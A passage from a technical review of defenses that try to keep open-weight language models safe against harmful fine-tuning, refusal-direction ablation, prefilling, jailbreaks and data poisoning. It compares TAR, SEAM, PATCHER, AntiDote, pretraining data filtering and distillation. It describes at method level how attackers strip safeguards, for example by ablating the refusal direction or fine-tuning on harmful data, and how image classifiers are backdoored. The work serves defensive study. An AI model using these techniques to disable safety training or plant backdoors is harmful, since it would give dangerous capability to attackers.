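That worry applies to many defenses against harmful fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 of them and found that each makes narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some assume a small disturbance or a short simulated attack, some scramble the activations the model has during training, and some, like SEAM, link harmful behavior to ordinary behavior. Once the weights are public, an attacker doesn't have to stay within those assumptions.

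### Repeated and longer fine-tuning

Small changes to the attack are often enough to break these defenses. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the fine-tuning attacks from the TAR paper on the released model. They used the original code and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The TAR paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60% for all three. The best attempt is a better measure than the average because an attacker needs only one success.

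They also found a likely reason TAR sometimes works. When an attacker starts fine-tuning a TAR model, the first gradients are enormous, and the resulting updates seem to break the model. Starting with smaller steps largely removed this effect, and the attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Much of TAR's resistance may therefore come from unstable training, which attackers can avoid.

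Fine-tuning the TAR model on text it was meant to retain, which contained no dangerous biology, also restored most of its WMDP-Bio accuracy, so the knowledge was still in the weights. RepNoise is a defense that pushes activations on harmful content toward random noise. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions.

Qi and colleagues also changed only the input. TAR's first public release scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A model could score about that well by always choosing the longest option, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model knew the answers. It does show that a low score in one format is little evidence of a low score in another. The second release did not have this weakness, but it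 had become overcautious about harmless biology questions.

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They built six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster but not TAR or SEAM, into four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three different learning rates (step sizes). In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 at the end, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

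A defense could slow an attack greatly and still count as a failure, so the figure of 72 out of 72 makes the defenses look weaker than they were. In one run, the score rose by only 0.022. A defense called VAA kept the score of one model, Zephyr-7B, below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was much less capable than the undefended Zephyr from the start. The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence against the defenses, because six quite different ones ended up making almost no difference. Some of the other runs also damaged the model's general ability, which is a partial success for the defender. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that these defenses mostly delay an attack.

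### Simulating longer attacks

If short simulated attacks are the problem, a developer can simulate longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model on safe answers with the loss

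L = ½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ)

so that the model answers safely both with and without the attack. TAR computes new attacks for every outer step. PATCHER uses the same δ for 1,000 training steps before computing another, which is what makes the longer attack affordable. The whole procedure takes about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The paper supports this with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient, relative to the gradient the defender would want. If the real attack takes T steps and the simulated one takes S, with S no larger than T, the error is at most about

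η (M₁T + M₂G(T − S))

η is the learning rate, M₁ and M₂ limit how quickly the attacker's and defender's gradients change, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradients relative to the defender's. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which is zero when S = T. The first term remains, so the bound gives only a weak guarantee against a very long attack.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, simulated attacks of 50 steps did not give robust protection. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks were lengthened to 300 steps, then leveled off. After an attack that mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 math problems, the ASR on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. When the attacker used harmful data from another source, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%, so the protection was much weaker against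 data unlike that in the simulated attacks. A higher learning rate, a different optimizer or DPO training also weakened it.

The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. The drop from 56.0% to 18.2% is based on one AI judge's grades. When four other judges graded the same attack, PATCHER still did best, but it reduced the ASR by only 5.5 to 9.2 points. Most of the difference comes from the model with ordinary safety training, which had an ASR of 19.5% to 31.1% under the other judges instead of 56.0%.

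### Refusal ablation and prefilling

These defenses train on the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, so they may not resist refusal ablation, which can also be done by changing the weights. A model would resist that change if it resisted all weight changes of the same size. SEAM has a more basic limitation because its trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient, and refusal ablation and prefilling don't use a gradient.

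Kuo and colleagues tested prefilling and ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no defense, with SEAM, and with TAR. For prefilling, they started every answer with the same short, agreeable phrase. For ablation, they removed the refusal direction from one of 32 layers at one of three strengths, which gave 96 edited models. They counted ablation as successful on a request if any of these models complied. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on three standard sets of harmful requests.

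| Requests and attack | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, no attack | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| BeaverTails, prefilling | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| BeaverTails, ablation | 85 | 73 | 26 |
| AdvBench, no attack | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench, prefilling | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| AdvBench, ablation | 97 | 96 | 62 or 68 |
| HarmBench, no attack | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| HarmBench, prefilling | 11 | 10 | 27 |
| HarmBench, ablation | 97 | 93 | 33 or 77 |

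Two cells hold two numbers each because the paper reports different results for the same attack in different tables. On HarmBench, 77% is much more plausible than 33%, because trying 20 of the edited models at random gave an attack success rate of 66%, and trying more of them can't lower the rate.

SEAM barely helped against ablation, lowering the ASR by 12 points on BeaverTails and by 4 or less on AdvBench and HarmBench. With only ten of the 96 edited models, chosen in advance using other requests, the attacker still reached an ASR on SEAM of 70% on BeaverTails, 96% on AdvBench and 93% on HarmBench. SEAM made prefilling less successful on the Llama model, but on a small Qwen model prefilling worked more often with SEAM (34%) than without it (27%).

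TAR cut the success rate of ablation by 59 percentage points on BeaverTails and, if we take the higher figures, by 29 on AdvBench and 20 on HarmBench. It did not consistently protect against prefilling. Without any attack, the TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues had also found that the TAR model they tested answered some harmful requests that the original model refused.

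TAR also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU from 68.0% to 47.4%, whereas with SEAM it was 63.0%. Since guessing scores 25%, TAR removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. This makes the lower success rates harder to interpret, because a less capable model gives fewer harmful answers that are good enough to count. Ablation damaged the TAR model further, making its answers to ordinary instructions less like the reference answers, while those of the undefended and SEAM models became more like them.

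The result also varied between models. On models with 1 to 2 billion weights, TAR lowered the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 68% to 16% for Llama and from 70% to 26% for Qwen, but only from 93% to 76% for Google's Gemma.

Kuo and colleagues think such defenses fail because the model keeps the harmful knowledge it learned in pretraining, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. They also found that after ablation, TAR's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly than SEAM's, which might explain why TAR did better. But they made this comparison by looking at plots, and did not test whether clearer separation causes the robustness.

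*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a workshop study, found broadly similar results. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. One attack was refusal ablation. The other combined prefilling with a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). Both substantially increased the rate of harmful answers. Only the Llama model had a defense designed specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning, so the study adds more evidence about self-destruction than about TAR.

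### Adding ablation to the training

TAR's basic method works with other attacks in the inner loop. Kuo and colleagues replaced the simulated fine-tuning with simulated ablation and called the result abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At regular intervals during training, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It temporarily makes that edit, computes the weight change that would make harmful answers less likely in the edited model, and applies that change to the original model. A second term in the loss preserves ordinary behavior.

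They then attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both fine-tuning and ablation. The fine-tuning data contained 10% harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on BeaverTails, in percent.

| Defense | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
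| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART lowered the success rate of ablation by 34 points but did not change that of fine-tuning. TAR and ART together protected against both attacks, though ablation still succeeded on two out of three requests. On the small Gemma model, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% and that of prefilling from 20% to 5%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests.

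This table covers both surfaces, so we can calculate transfer ratios from it. TAR lowered fine-tuning success by 26.2 points and ablation success by 16, a ratio of 0.61. Vaccine's ratio is about 1, which makes sense for a defense that trains on activation changes. SEAM's is 0.31, but this means little because SEAM lowered fine-tuning success by only 3.2 points. All three ratios are rough estimates because the ablation attack had many attempts at each request and the fine-tuning attack had one.

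Ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in this experiment but only 26% of the time in the earlier table, which also used BeaverTails. The main difference seems to be the judge, which was made for HarmBench in the earlier table and for BeaverTails here. Ablation succeeded less often against TAR than against the undefended model under both judges, by 59 points with the HarmBench judge and 16 with the BeaverTails judge. So "partial transfer" is a fair description, but it would be a mistake to rely on the 26%.

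Other groups are working on the same problem. *INSEP* (2026), for example, proposes making the refusal direction inseparable as a defense against ablation.

### Jailbreaks

The image-classifier experiments with SAM suggested that training on weight changes gives some protection against changed inputs. The PATCHER experiments tested this on a language model. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench in percent. The third attack, in-context examples, puts several harmful requests and answers in the prompt before the real request.

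| Defense | Fine-tuning | GCG | In-context examples | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 56.0 | 53.5 | 12.0 | 95.5 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 85.0 | 52.5 | 99.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 44.0 | 9.0 | 85.5 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 67.5 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| LAT | not tested | 47.0 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |

PATCHER was never trained on jailbreaks, but it did at least as well against them as LAT, which developers use for that purpose. Its transfer ratio is about 1.0 for GCG, 1.1 for PAIR, and 0.3 for in-context examples, which rarely worked in the first place. If these results hold, they are the strongest evidence in this section that robustness can transfer from weights to inputs. But more than half of the PAIR attacks still worked, and the paper did not regrade the jailbreak results with the other four judges. Regrading the fine-tuning results with those judges had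 sharply reduced PATCHER's advantage.

Vaccine and TAR did worse than ordinary safety training against every attack in the table. The comparison may be unfair to TAR, because the experimenters stopped its training after 250 outer steps to keep training budgets similar. They also tested TAR's official release on Llama-3-8B, where it did better than safety training against fine-tuning on AdvBench (80.8% and 90.7%) but worse on BeaverTails (64.8% and 48.3%). Vaccine's results are harder to discount, and they conflict with those of Kuo and colleagues, who found that it helped against both fine-tuning and ablation. One difference is that Kuo and colleagues started with a model that already refused harmful requests, whereas the PATCHER experiments added each defense to a model with no previous safety training.

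### AntiDote

The broadest claim of transfer comes from Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote* (2026). Their defense trains against an attacker that is itself a neural network. This network reads the model's activations on a harmful request and produces a patch, a small set of weight changes designed to make the model comply with that request. The attacker and the model take turns. The attacker learns to write more damaging patches, and the model learns to answer safely despite them, with the loss

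L_safe = −log σ(log P(safe answer) − log P(harmful answer))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the probabilities come from the patched model. A separate loss, computed without the patch, preserves general ability.

AntiDote's robustness might transfer to prompts, because a prompt acts like a weight change that varies with the input, and AntiDote's patches also vary with the input. TAR, Booster and PATCHER train on weight changes that are the same for every input.

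Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, with up to 27 billion weights, on data that was 20% harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unsafe answers was 38.1% with ordinary training, 28.5% with TAR, 8.8% with Booster and 5.9% with AntiDote. They report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than other defenses in tests with 52 attacks on prompts, activations and weights, and that its scores on general tests fell by less than 0.5%.

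These tests are broader than those of Kuo and colleagues but much less informative. The paper shows the 52 results only as shades of color in a chart, so readers can't calculate how much protection carried over to each surface. The four attacks it discusses by name are all prompts. AntiDote did well against role-playing and adversarial suffixes. Booster and TAR did slightly better against hypothetical framing and against prompts that bury the harmful request among harmless instructions.

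The results for Booster are another reason for caution. In the AntiDote experiments, Booster reduced the share of unsafe answers on Llama-3.1-8B by about three-quarters. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, Booster lowered the ASR only from 76.6% to 71.8%. In the longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, it made almost no difference on that model at the highest learning rate. The test sets differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the fine-tuning attack in the AntiDote experiments was probably easier to resist. None of the later evaluations included AntiDote, so all the evidence that its robustness transfers comes from its developers.

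## Removing dangerous material from the training data

The defenses discussed so far mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are designed to stop people from getting it out. A developer can instead remove text containing that knowledge before pretraining, so the model never learns it. This gives some protection against prompts, activation changes and fine-tuning. Removing the text fails as a defense when the attacker supplies the missing knowledge, and it does little about harms that require no special knowledge.

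### What an attack can recover

Suppose a model's training data included a town's bus timetable, and the developer then trained the model never to give out the times. A jailbreak, refusal ablation or a little fine-tuning might still extract them, because the times are still in the weights. If the timetable had never been in the data, the same attacks would produce only a guess.

To get dangerous information from a model that never learned it, an attacker has to supply that information, and some attacks can supply more than others. An optimized suffix of a few dozen characters carries very little, while a long prompt can hold a whole document and fine-tuning can teach the model thousands of them. Fine-tuning on everything the developer removed would amount to finishing the pretraining. We should therefore expect a filtered model to resist attacks that teach it little, but not those that teach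 it a lot, whether they target its inputs, weights or training data.

A model can still learn some of the material that filtering was meant to remove, because filters miss things and the model may work out a missing fact from related ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

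### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea. Their filter for dangerous biology has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on topics close to biological weapons. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small text classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove.

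The models have 6.9 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first phase used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of following instructions. The "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

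In a test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering with both stages throughout added only 0.83% to the computation for a training run. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs.

The table gives accuracy in percent before any attack. The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 WMDP-Bio questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the cloze test, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to each answer separately. Guessing scores 25% on both. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

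| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because some questions still reward general test-taking tricks. Lack of practice with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores, because a filtered and an unfiltered model each gained about two points when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions.

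Even the unfiltered model scored only 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so these experiments don't show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a more capable model.

### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt attack. The first put 16 solved questions before the real question, and the second used GCG to find a single string that would help with many questions. The filtered models resisted both attacks better than the unfiltered model. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against the optimized string, but worse against the solved questions.

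For the activation attack, O'Brien and colleagues searched for one set of changes to a model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while it answered new questions. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice, but not on the cloze test. They suspect that the changes taught the models to choose better between options. That seems likely, since a fixed set of changes fitted to 32 questions can hold little information about the answers to hundreds of others. Activation attacks may therefore be less of a threat to filtered models than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

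The differences were larger for fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. We'd expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has and filtering keeps the model from learning it, because Wikipedia text can disturb a safeguard without teaching much virology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning by training the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of paper that the filter was meant to remove. Filtering resisted this attack better than the other defenses did, and they put its advantage over existing post-training methods at more than a factor of ten. The attackers' data was also unusually good, since it included papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. But the filter's keywords came from the same collection of papers, so the filter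 was well matched to the test.

Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle for someone who already has the data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs around $50 (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that the main obstacle would be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. How much protection the need for data gives depends on the topic. An attacker can download published papers, but would find it much harder to collect unpublished laboratory know-how.

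O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false beliefs would resist fine-tuning better than ignorance does. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts, either subtly or blatantly, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This slightly slowed the models' learning during harmful fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. It didn't help against the other attacks, and it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, even though the facts were wrong. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent set of false beliefs.

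### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Models trained on filtered data can still use the removed material when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 of the removed papers. The closed-book version gives the model only the question, and the open-book version adds the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, much like the unfiltered model.

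Models increasingly search the web themselves, so an attacker may not need to find the passage. But the test questions were meant to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract, so the results show that filtered models can find an answer in a passage, not that they could plan a project from many papers. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can search for the information gains less from a model that merely repeats it. For closed models, the weakness could be useful, because a company could filter its model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

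Circuit breaking fills this gap because it acts on the activations that dangerous text produces, wherever the knowledge came from. Models with circuit breaking often failed the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it more resistant to solved examples in the prompt and to activation attacks.

No model resisted fine-tuning followed by the open-book test, not even those with both defenses. The earlier results suggest that this is because fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking, even when the text is harmless, and the abstract then supplies the information that filtering removed.

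### Knowledge, willingness and general skill

Filtering works less well at preventing toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two chat models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), each with 1.7 billion weights. One had been trained on data from which toxic and harmful text was removed. They attacked both models and had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 harmful requests. After 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly safer than the unfiltered one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models, but training them to give incompetent answers to harmful requests mostly failed.

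These models are small, but the contrast with the biology results makes sense. A model can't recite a laboratory method it has never read, but it can learn to be rude or obliging from a few examples in a prompt, because neither requires particular facts. Some exposure to harmful text may also help a model recognize what it should refuse. This fits another technique in *Safety Pretraining*, which rewrites harmful text instead of deleting it, for example as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the ideas are sensitive.

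The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. Conversely, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which deals with toxicity and harm in general, cautions that its method probably needs more work for topics such as bioweapons. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting about 0.001% or less of a model's weights sharply reduces its harmful answers, although the model then refuses too much. The same approach could not isolate factual knowledge. If a model's willingness to give harmful answers depends on a few weights and its knowledge is spread over many, that would help explain why developers can train a model to refuse after pretraining but have trouble making it forget.

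General skills, such as reading a paper or debugging a program, are the hardest to filter out because a model learns them from nearly all of its training data, and removing that data would ruin the model for everyone. Even within biology, a narrow filter may leave enough information for a capable model to infer what was removed, while a broad one would make the model less useful to scientists.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. Models that had never seen medical words refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more often. But they had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily get them to discuss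 neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease. When the filter removed whole documents instead of single words, the models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Later tests of filtering

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested filtering independently at Anthropic. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, while O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed a little under half on the full WMDP-Bio test. General abilities did not drop significantly. The classifier that did best on synthetic test documents was a poor filter. When they added it as a second check, the model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model. They did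 not test the filtered model against fine-tuning or prompts containing the missing information.

Three groups have since found that filtering has more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At that size, a model trained without medical words predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model given 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn the details of each subject, which they can't learn if the filter has removed the text about it.

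Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion weights. Unfiltered models got better with size at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. However, most of the lost performance was in a single family of viruses, and fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of it. Fine-tuning took more computation for larger models but cost only $47 to $79 for the largest.

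Filtering can also be much easier to undo than the figure of 10,000 steps suggests. *DETER* removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical, then measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Defense | 113 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
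| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering single words | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

For the larger model, document filtering withstood only 100,000 tokens, about 1/3,000 of the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used. The two figures measure different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on knowing the style of such papers, which a model can learn quickly, whereas answering a question about a specific virus requires knowing the fact. The *DETER* models were also much smaller. Still, the comparison is a good reason to state how researchers measured recovery when quoting the number of steps a filter withstands.

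The last row is *DETER*'s own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The attack then required 20 times the resources on a model with 1 billion weights, but only three times on one with 113 million. The method hardly affected the model's predictions of other text.

All of these methods depend on finding the dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labeling at scale the critical challenge for filtering. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of their data, the filtered models still predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. Their own method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and directs most of the learning about that subject into the module, which the developer can delete before release. What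 the model learns from unlabeled text on the subject also tends to end up there. With half of the data labeled, the figure for this method was 60%. With complete labels, it works about as well as filtering. A single training run can also produce versions of the model with different subjects removed.

It's hard to tell how much of this developers have adopted. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful material, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

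### Distillation

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data may not have to start again. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test whether a model that behaves as if it lacks some knowledge is as hard to retrain as one that really lacks it.

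Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two gave almost identical probabilities. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

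So two models can respond to ordinary inputs in nearly the same way and still differ greatly under fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that good behavior on one attack surface doesn't imply robustness on another. It also suggests a defense in which developers suppress the dangerous knowledge with ordinary unlearning and then distill the result into a new student model. The student copies the behavior without inheriting the weights that held the knowledge.

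Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

θ is the weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which avoids most of the labeling problem.

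Most of this evidence comes from removing Korean or arithmetic from very small models, and the fine-tuning attacks in the copying experiment lasted only 500 steps. The protection also depends on how well the teacher unlearned. In arithmetic, RMU unlearned multiplication and division less cleanly than another method, and distilling the RMU model gave weaker protection. Distillation alone also gives no reason to expect the student to ignore a dangerous passage in the prompt, since the student becomes as good at reading as its teacher.

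## Adversarial training and poisoned data in image classifiers

Data poisoning gives an attacker some influence over what a model learns. Developers who already use adversarial training might hope that it also protects a classifier against poisoned training images, which would mean that robustness transfers from inputs to training data.

In experiments on image classifiers, adversarial training undoes most of the damage from small changes spread across the training set. It can also stop backdoors with faint triggers almost completely, but it often makes backdoors with small, bold triggers easier to plant.

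### Three aims of poisoning

Suppose a company collects photographs from the web to train a classifier for road signs. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) distinguish three goals that someone who poisons those photographs might have. An availability attack makes the classifier inaccurate in general. A targeted attack makes it misread one particular photograph, which the attacker chooses in advance and doesn't need to alter. A backdoor attack makes it misread any sign that carries a trigger, such as a certain sticker, so that it reads a stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign.

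The company will probably notice an availability attack, because the classifier will do badly in ordinary tests. The other two attacks leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and checking the labels by hand may not help either. A careful person could spot a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker mislabels the poisoned images, but in a clean-label attack every poisoned image keeps its correct label.

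### A bound on the damage from small changes

In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), Tao, Feng and colleagues study clean-label availability attacks, in which the attacker changes each training image by at most a distance e. They prove that adversarial training limits the damage.

Let x be a clean image with label y, and let x′ be the poisoned version. The developer sees only x′. Adversarial training searches the images z within e of x′ for the one with the highest loss, then trains the classifier f to lower that loss. The clean image x is among the images it searches, because x is as far from x′ as x′ is from x. The highest loss in the set can't be lower than the loss at x, so

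L(f(x), y) ≤ max over |z − x′| ≤ e of L(f(z), y)

The classifier's average loss on clean images is at most its average worst-case loss on poisoned images. Adversarial training reduces this worst-case loss, and so lowers the upper bound on the clean loss. This is the containment argument again, with the clean image as the "attack" that falls inside the protected set.

For example, the attacker might raise the brightness of a single-pixel image from 0.50 to 0.53. A developer who then trains against changes of up to 0.03 covers every brightness from 0.50 to 0.56, including the original. Training against changes of up to 0.02 covers only 0.51 to 0.55, which misses the original, so the bound no longer applies.

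The developer therefore has to guess e, and has to measure distance in the same way as the attacker. If the guess is too high, the bound still holds but may be too loose to be useful. The labels must also be correct. Even then, the bound doesn't guarantee good accuracy, because the worst-case loss may be high and, in practice, the search finds only an approximate worst case.

### What the attacker exploits

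Tao and colleagues explain the attack with much the same example that Zhang and colleagues used for SAM, in which a classifier can rely on one strong feature or many weak ones. The label y is either +1 or −1. The strong feature has a mean of y, each weak feature has a mean of 0.01y, and every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is 92% accurate according to the paper's formulas.

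An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.02 can change each one's average to −0.01y, so that it indicates the wrong class. A classifier trained on this data has 50% accuracy on clean data, no better than guessing. Adversarial training with the same limit makes the classifier use only the strong feature, which gives 84% accuracy. It would also reach 84% if nobody had poisoned the data, so the defense lowers accuracy by eight points when there is no attack.

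The experiments gave a similar result. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on poisoned training images. Both the attacker and the defender could change each color value by up to 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
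| Changes from a trained generator | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Changes toward a wrong class | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Changes toward the correct class | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

The last attack is the simplest. The attacker generates one faint random pattern for each class and adds it to every image in that class, which took about six seconds. The network apparently learned to classify images by these patterns instead of their content, so it performed poorly on test images, which had no patterns. The trained generator took about five days and did less damage.

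In a separate test with an attack limit of 0.5, measured as the total length of the change, the defender did best with limits between about 0.1 and 0.4. This suggests that these particular attacks can be countered with a smaller limit than the bound requires, though a cleverer attack might use the full 0.5.

The shape of the set of allowed changes matters more. Tao and colleagues also used images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, with the digit always matching the vehicle. Networks learned only the digit. When the digits were random, an ordinary network classified 49.1% of the vehicles correctly, and one trained against small changes to every pixel classified 51.6% correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the training attack could change the digit in any way but had to leave the vehicle alone. However, Tao and colleagues knew which half of the image held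 the shortcut, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not have that information.

### A faint trigger on handwritten digits

A backdoor needs room in the classifier for a second rule that never applies to ordinary data. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) call this room memorization capacity and prove that the kind of backdoor they study is possible only if this capacity is above zero.

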